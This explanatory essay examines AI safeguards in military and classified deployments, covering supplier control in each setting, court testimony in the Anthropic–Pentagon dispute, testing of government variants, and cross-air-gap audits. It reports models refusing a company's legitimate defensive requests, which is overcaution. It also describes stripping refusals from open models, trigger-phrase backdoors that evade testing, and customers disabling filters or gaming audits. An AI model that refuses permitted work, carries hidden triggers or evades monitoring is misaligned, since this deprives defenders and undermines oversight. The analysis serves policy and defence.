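The system also has to give defenders access. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. Suppliers could measure how often safeguards block defensive work by testing each tier on the same set of real defensive tasks, chosen by outsiders, and publishing the refusal rates.

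Neither test would show whether the public is safer. That requires comparing organisations that have access with similar ones that don't. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support for water utilities, local governments and other defenders with little money. If more qualify than it can enrol at once, OpenAI could randomise the order of enrolment and let independent researchers compare how quickly early and late entrants repair serious flaws and how often intruders break in. Faster repairs and fewer break-ins among the early group would be good evidence of a defensive benefit. If attackers were by then using open models as capable as the restricted ones, that benefit would be a reason to widen access, because the restrictions would mostly be slowing down defenders.

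## Can a supplier's safeguards be tested and enforced on classified networks?

Trained refusals are built into a model's weights, but filters, monitoring and account suspension need somebody to operate them. On a classified network, that person usually works for the government or one of its contractors, so a supplier may promise safeguards that it can't run or even observe.

### Four places to run a model

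The table shows the usual position for a closed model, one whose weights the developer doesn't publish. Contracts can change some of the entries.

| Setting | Can the supplier see prompts? | Run misuse classifiers? | Update the model? | Cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own cloud | Yes, within the privacy terms | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes, one account at a time |
| Government cloud, run by a cloud company | Usually not | Only through the cloud company | By giving the cloud company a new version | Only through the cloud company or the contract |
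| Isolated classified network | No, except through cleared staff whom the customer admits | Only if the customer or cleared staff operate them | By delivering a replacement for the customer to test and install | No, but it can withhold the next version |
| Device in the field | No | Only a filter small enough to fit on the device | When someone reconnects or reloads the device | No |

If a supply clerk asks a model on the supplier's own cloud how to make a nerve agent, a classifier can block the answer and the supplier can close the account that day. In a government cloud, the same classifier works only if the cloud provider has installed it and the agency has left it on, and the supplier might never learn of the question.

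A filter can work just as well on an isolated network, since it doesn't need the internet, but the supplier can't tell from outside whether it is running. OpenAI tries to keep some control there through cloud-only terms and cleared staff. But the contract pages that The Intercept obtained describe the company's engineers as helping government employees install and use the system. Any right to inspect prompts or veto a configuration would have to be in the redacted oversight section or another document.

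A supplier has the least control over a model on a device in the field. A drone's computer would normally carry a much smaller model than Claude or ChatGPT, perhaps with no room for a second model to act as a filter. The logs stay on board until someone retrieves them, and an enemy who recovers the wreck may get the weights. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August about fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. That software isn't necessarily a language model, and selling the chips gives Nvidia no control over the software.

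### What each side told the courts

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the most detailed account of whether a supplier can control its model remotely, in a declaration for the California case. He said that Anthropic only supplies the model to the department or a prime contractor, and can't view prompts, alter the model or shut it down afterwards. According to AIChief, a website that summarised the declaration, he also said there was no hidden backdoor and no way to send unauthorised updates to an air-gapped system.

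Ramasamy said a deployed model is static, so it doesn't change with use. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department then tests and installs in place of the old one. This contradicted the risk memorandum of 2 March, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced".

Michael's account changed within a week. In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

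Anthropic made the same case to the D.C. Circuit in an April filing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the government dropped its claim about control after deployment, but the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. On Ramasamy's account, Anthropic could only offer updates, because the department decides whether to install them.

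Ramasamy works for Anthropic, so his word alone would deserve some caution. But the department controls the networks and did not contradict him, though it could have done so with evidence from its own engineers. His account is therefore fairly reliable for Claude Gov. It may not hold for a supplier whose staff help run the service inside the network.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude in war

TechSpot and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera, report that the military used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, but neither describes what Claude did. Someone at Anthropic questioned Palantir afterwards, as one would expect if Anthropic had no access to the logs.

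The reports about Iran are more specific. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal story that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for tasks including "target identification". TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a summary of a BBC investigation, says analysts used Palantir's Maven system to look through satellite images and drone footage. Claude and other language models then used the data to help identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions.

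The Intercept reported that an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, he said he didn't know.

His answer is believable because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, but it isn't evidence for or against Claude's involvement. To blame the model, an investigator would have to show that analysts used it on this target, that its output was wrong or misleading, and that the officers who approved the strike relied on that output. Press accounts of the wider campaign don't establish any of this. An outdated map or a bad human decision could have caused the same deaths, and someone could even have ignored a model's warning about the school. The department presumably has the target file, the record of who approved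 the strike, and any prompts and answers, but Anthropic can't check them.

### Who tests a government variant?

If a developer has trained a government variant to refuse less than the public model, the refusal rates in the public model's system card don't apply to the variant. Anthropic announced Claude Gov without test results, so outsiders can't compare it with the public model, though a classified report may contain the figures.

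The developers' safety frameworks carry over only partly to classified networks. A variant of a model that can help make biological weapons is just as capable as the original, so it should count as crossing the same threshold. But Anthropic's ASL-3 protections rely partly on blocking answers and suspending accounts, which Claude Gov's passive monitor can't do. Perhaps the Claude Gov models in use fell below the threshold, or perhaps Anthropic considers clearances, guards and isolation an adequate substitute. Either explanation could be reasonable, and the company could probably give it without revealing a secret.

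Cloud companies and the department test every new Claude model before it goes into service, comparing its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic only responds to the department's feedback and requests. Another of the company's court filings, quoted on longform.social, mentions an evaluation with the Department of Energy in a Top Secret environment in 2024. Secrecy therefore doesn't prevent the government from testing a frontier model thoroughly.

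These tests should give the department a good idea of whether Claude does its job. They may reveal less about misuse, because a team that wants the work done will score a refusal as an error. That is correct when a chemical-weapons analyst asks about a nerve agent, but a full answer should count as the error if the supply clerk asks. Testers need separate prompts for different kinds of user, and preferably some independence from the officials trying to deploy the model. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about half in the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's independent testing office.

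The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, which give it no power to block a sale. When the department renamed it in June 2025, its remit included unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its tests can show an agency what the underlying commercial model can do, but they don't replace testing the variant with the agency's own filters and settings. NSPM-11 leaves the standard test methods for classified systems to the national-security agencies.

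Michael's remaining fear, a deliberately "poisoned" model, is harder to test for. If testers try 10,000 typical prompts without a failure, they can infer from the 3/*n* rule that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.03%. But a saboteur could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and testers who don't know the phrase would probably never type it. As Judge Lin pointed out, many defence vendors could attempt something similar. Because testing could miss such sabotage, the department has reason to vet every supplier and keep a second model available.

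### Open-weight models and removable safeguards

If the developer gives the customer the weights and permission to change them, the customer can remove the safeguards. The department's May 2026 agreements include Nvidia, for its open Nemotron models, and Reflection AI, a start-up that was developing open models but had not yet released one.

An agency with an open model can leave out any separate filter. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on requests the model used to refuse, each followed by a full answer. A few hundred examples may be enough to stop the refusals. In many open models, engineers can also find the pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies a refusal and subtract it, with no further training. The agency can do all this without the developer's help, and the developer might not find out.

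Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge, so leaving detailed virology out of the training data would be a more durable safeguard, although a laboratory could add its own documents later.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source", according to TechSpot. He is right that the customer gains some security, because the agency can test the model for as long as it likes, keep a version it trusts, and continue to run it even if the developer objects. But a hidden trigger is hard to find even with access to the weights, so poisoning remains a concern. Open weights also help outside researchers, who can strip the safeguards from the published Nemotron and measure what it will do without them. They can't do that with Claude Gov, though they also couldn't test a version of Nemotron that the department had altered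 in secret.

Several companies with May agreements said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A developer that delivers modifiable weights can put that restriction in a licence but has no technical means of enforcing it. Open models also make safeguards less effective for suppliers that do keep control, because an agency can send a question blocked by OpenAI's filter to a modified open model. The answer may be worse, which matters much more for difficult science than for sorting documents.

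### How much leverage did Anthropic have?

The department's replacement of Claude is the best available test of a supplier's bargaining power. In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Maven relied on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An official said some staff had gone back to querying data by hand in programs such as Excel, while other users delayed switching because they expected the dispute to end.

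According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping models on a classified network takes only minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the model takes much longer. Installing a model is a small part of approving and rebuilding everything around it.

By June, the department was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements for Claude across its classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). In September, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the move was about 90% complete, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* puts this eight months after the designation, so the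 department missed its six-month deadline but finished well before Saunders had estimated.

The removal may not have been complete. The BBC's sources said that the department had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence the week before the announcement. One said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. It is unclear what Michael's 90% counted, so the remaining tenth could have included important work. On 20 November CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to a repost of the interview in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and added that the Pentagon was also not using Claude for supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses, such as defensive work with Mythos.

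Because Anthropic's model was hard to replace, the department kept using it for some months during a war while calling the company a security risk. Anthropic still did not get the contract terms it wanted. It did not try to exploit the dependence, and offered to help with a handover and to keep its models available on its proposed terms "for as long as required". The episode therefore shows how difficult an orderly replacement was, and a supplier that walked out might cause more trouble.

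Even then, the copies already on isolated networks would keep working. The department would lose technical support and new versions, which would matter more as competitors' models improved. Withholding the next model is thus a supplier's main technical leverage, but it is too slow to stop a particular misuse and is weaker now that the department has several suppliers. However, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the slow removal showed these systems can't simply be plugged in and run. A future supplier could become just as entrenched in one important system, even if the department has alternatives elsewhere.

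The department's leverage is also limited. Anthropic claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing. A very large developer can afford to refuse a defence contract, but a smaller one that depends on government sales might not survive doing so.

### Checks that could work across an air gap

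The agency's logs should record the prompt, answer, user, model version, risk score and any change to the filters, so that cleared inspectors can find misuse. The agency could write the logs to storage that ordinary administrators can't edit, to prevent anyone from quietly deleting an embarrassing session.

Inspectors would have to choose their samples carefully because misuse is probably rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves misuse. Inspectors who read 1,000 sessions at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no misuse. Now suppose 90% of the misuse is in the 1% of sessions with the highest risk scores. About one in 110 of those sessions would then involve misuse, and a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain about nine cases.

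The method works only for misuse that raises the scores. A classifier built to detect weapons chemistry may give a low score to a request to combine location records and list people's political views, because the request resembles routine data analysis. Inspectors should therefore also take a smaller random sample and search separately for large-scale work on Americans' data.

A supplier could learn from a joint audit whether its safeguards still work without seeing the department's prompts. The supplier would provide test questions on subjects such as pathogens and nerve agents, and a cleared assessor would enter them into the deployed system from several types of account. The supplier would receive only the share of questions the system answered, by subject and account type. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration used artificial prompts in a similar way to test their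 nuclear filter without exchanging real data. The department would have to agree not to tune the system to the test, and the assessor should keep some questions secret from both the supplier and the department.

The assessor could also compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the installed weights with one taken at delivery. Changing even one number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so the comparison would reveal unauthorised retraining, but not a missing filter or a new system prompt. The assessor would have to check those separately. An audit covers the system only on the day it takes place. Repeating it without notice, and after every change of model, would make it harder for the customer to restore the safeguards just for the visit.

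A supplier-operated switch that blocks requests would be stronger, but it would conflict with NSPM-11's rule on interference unless the government approved it. An automatic alert to the inspector would be easier to accept because it wouldn't interrupt an operation. But the alert would come too late to stop a user from receiving a dangerous answer, so filters for CBRN questions should still block in real time, and the agency should run them.

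After a strike that kills civilians, investigators could check whether a model helped choose the target, and could preserve its prompts and answers. They could tell the supplier whether its model was involved and describe any error in general terms, so the supplier could look for the same fault in other versions. Amodei would then have known the answer to Bloomberg's question, even if he couldn't share it. But this requires the department to keep the records and admit that a model was involved, and it might refuse to do either during a war.
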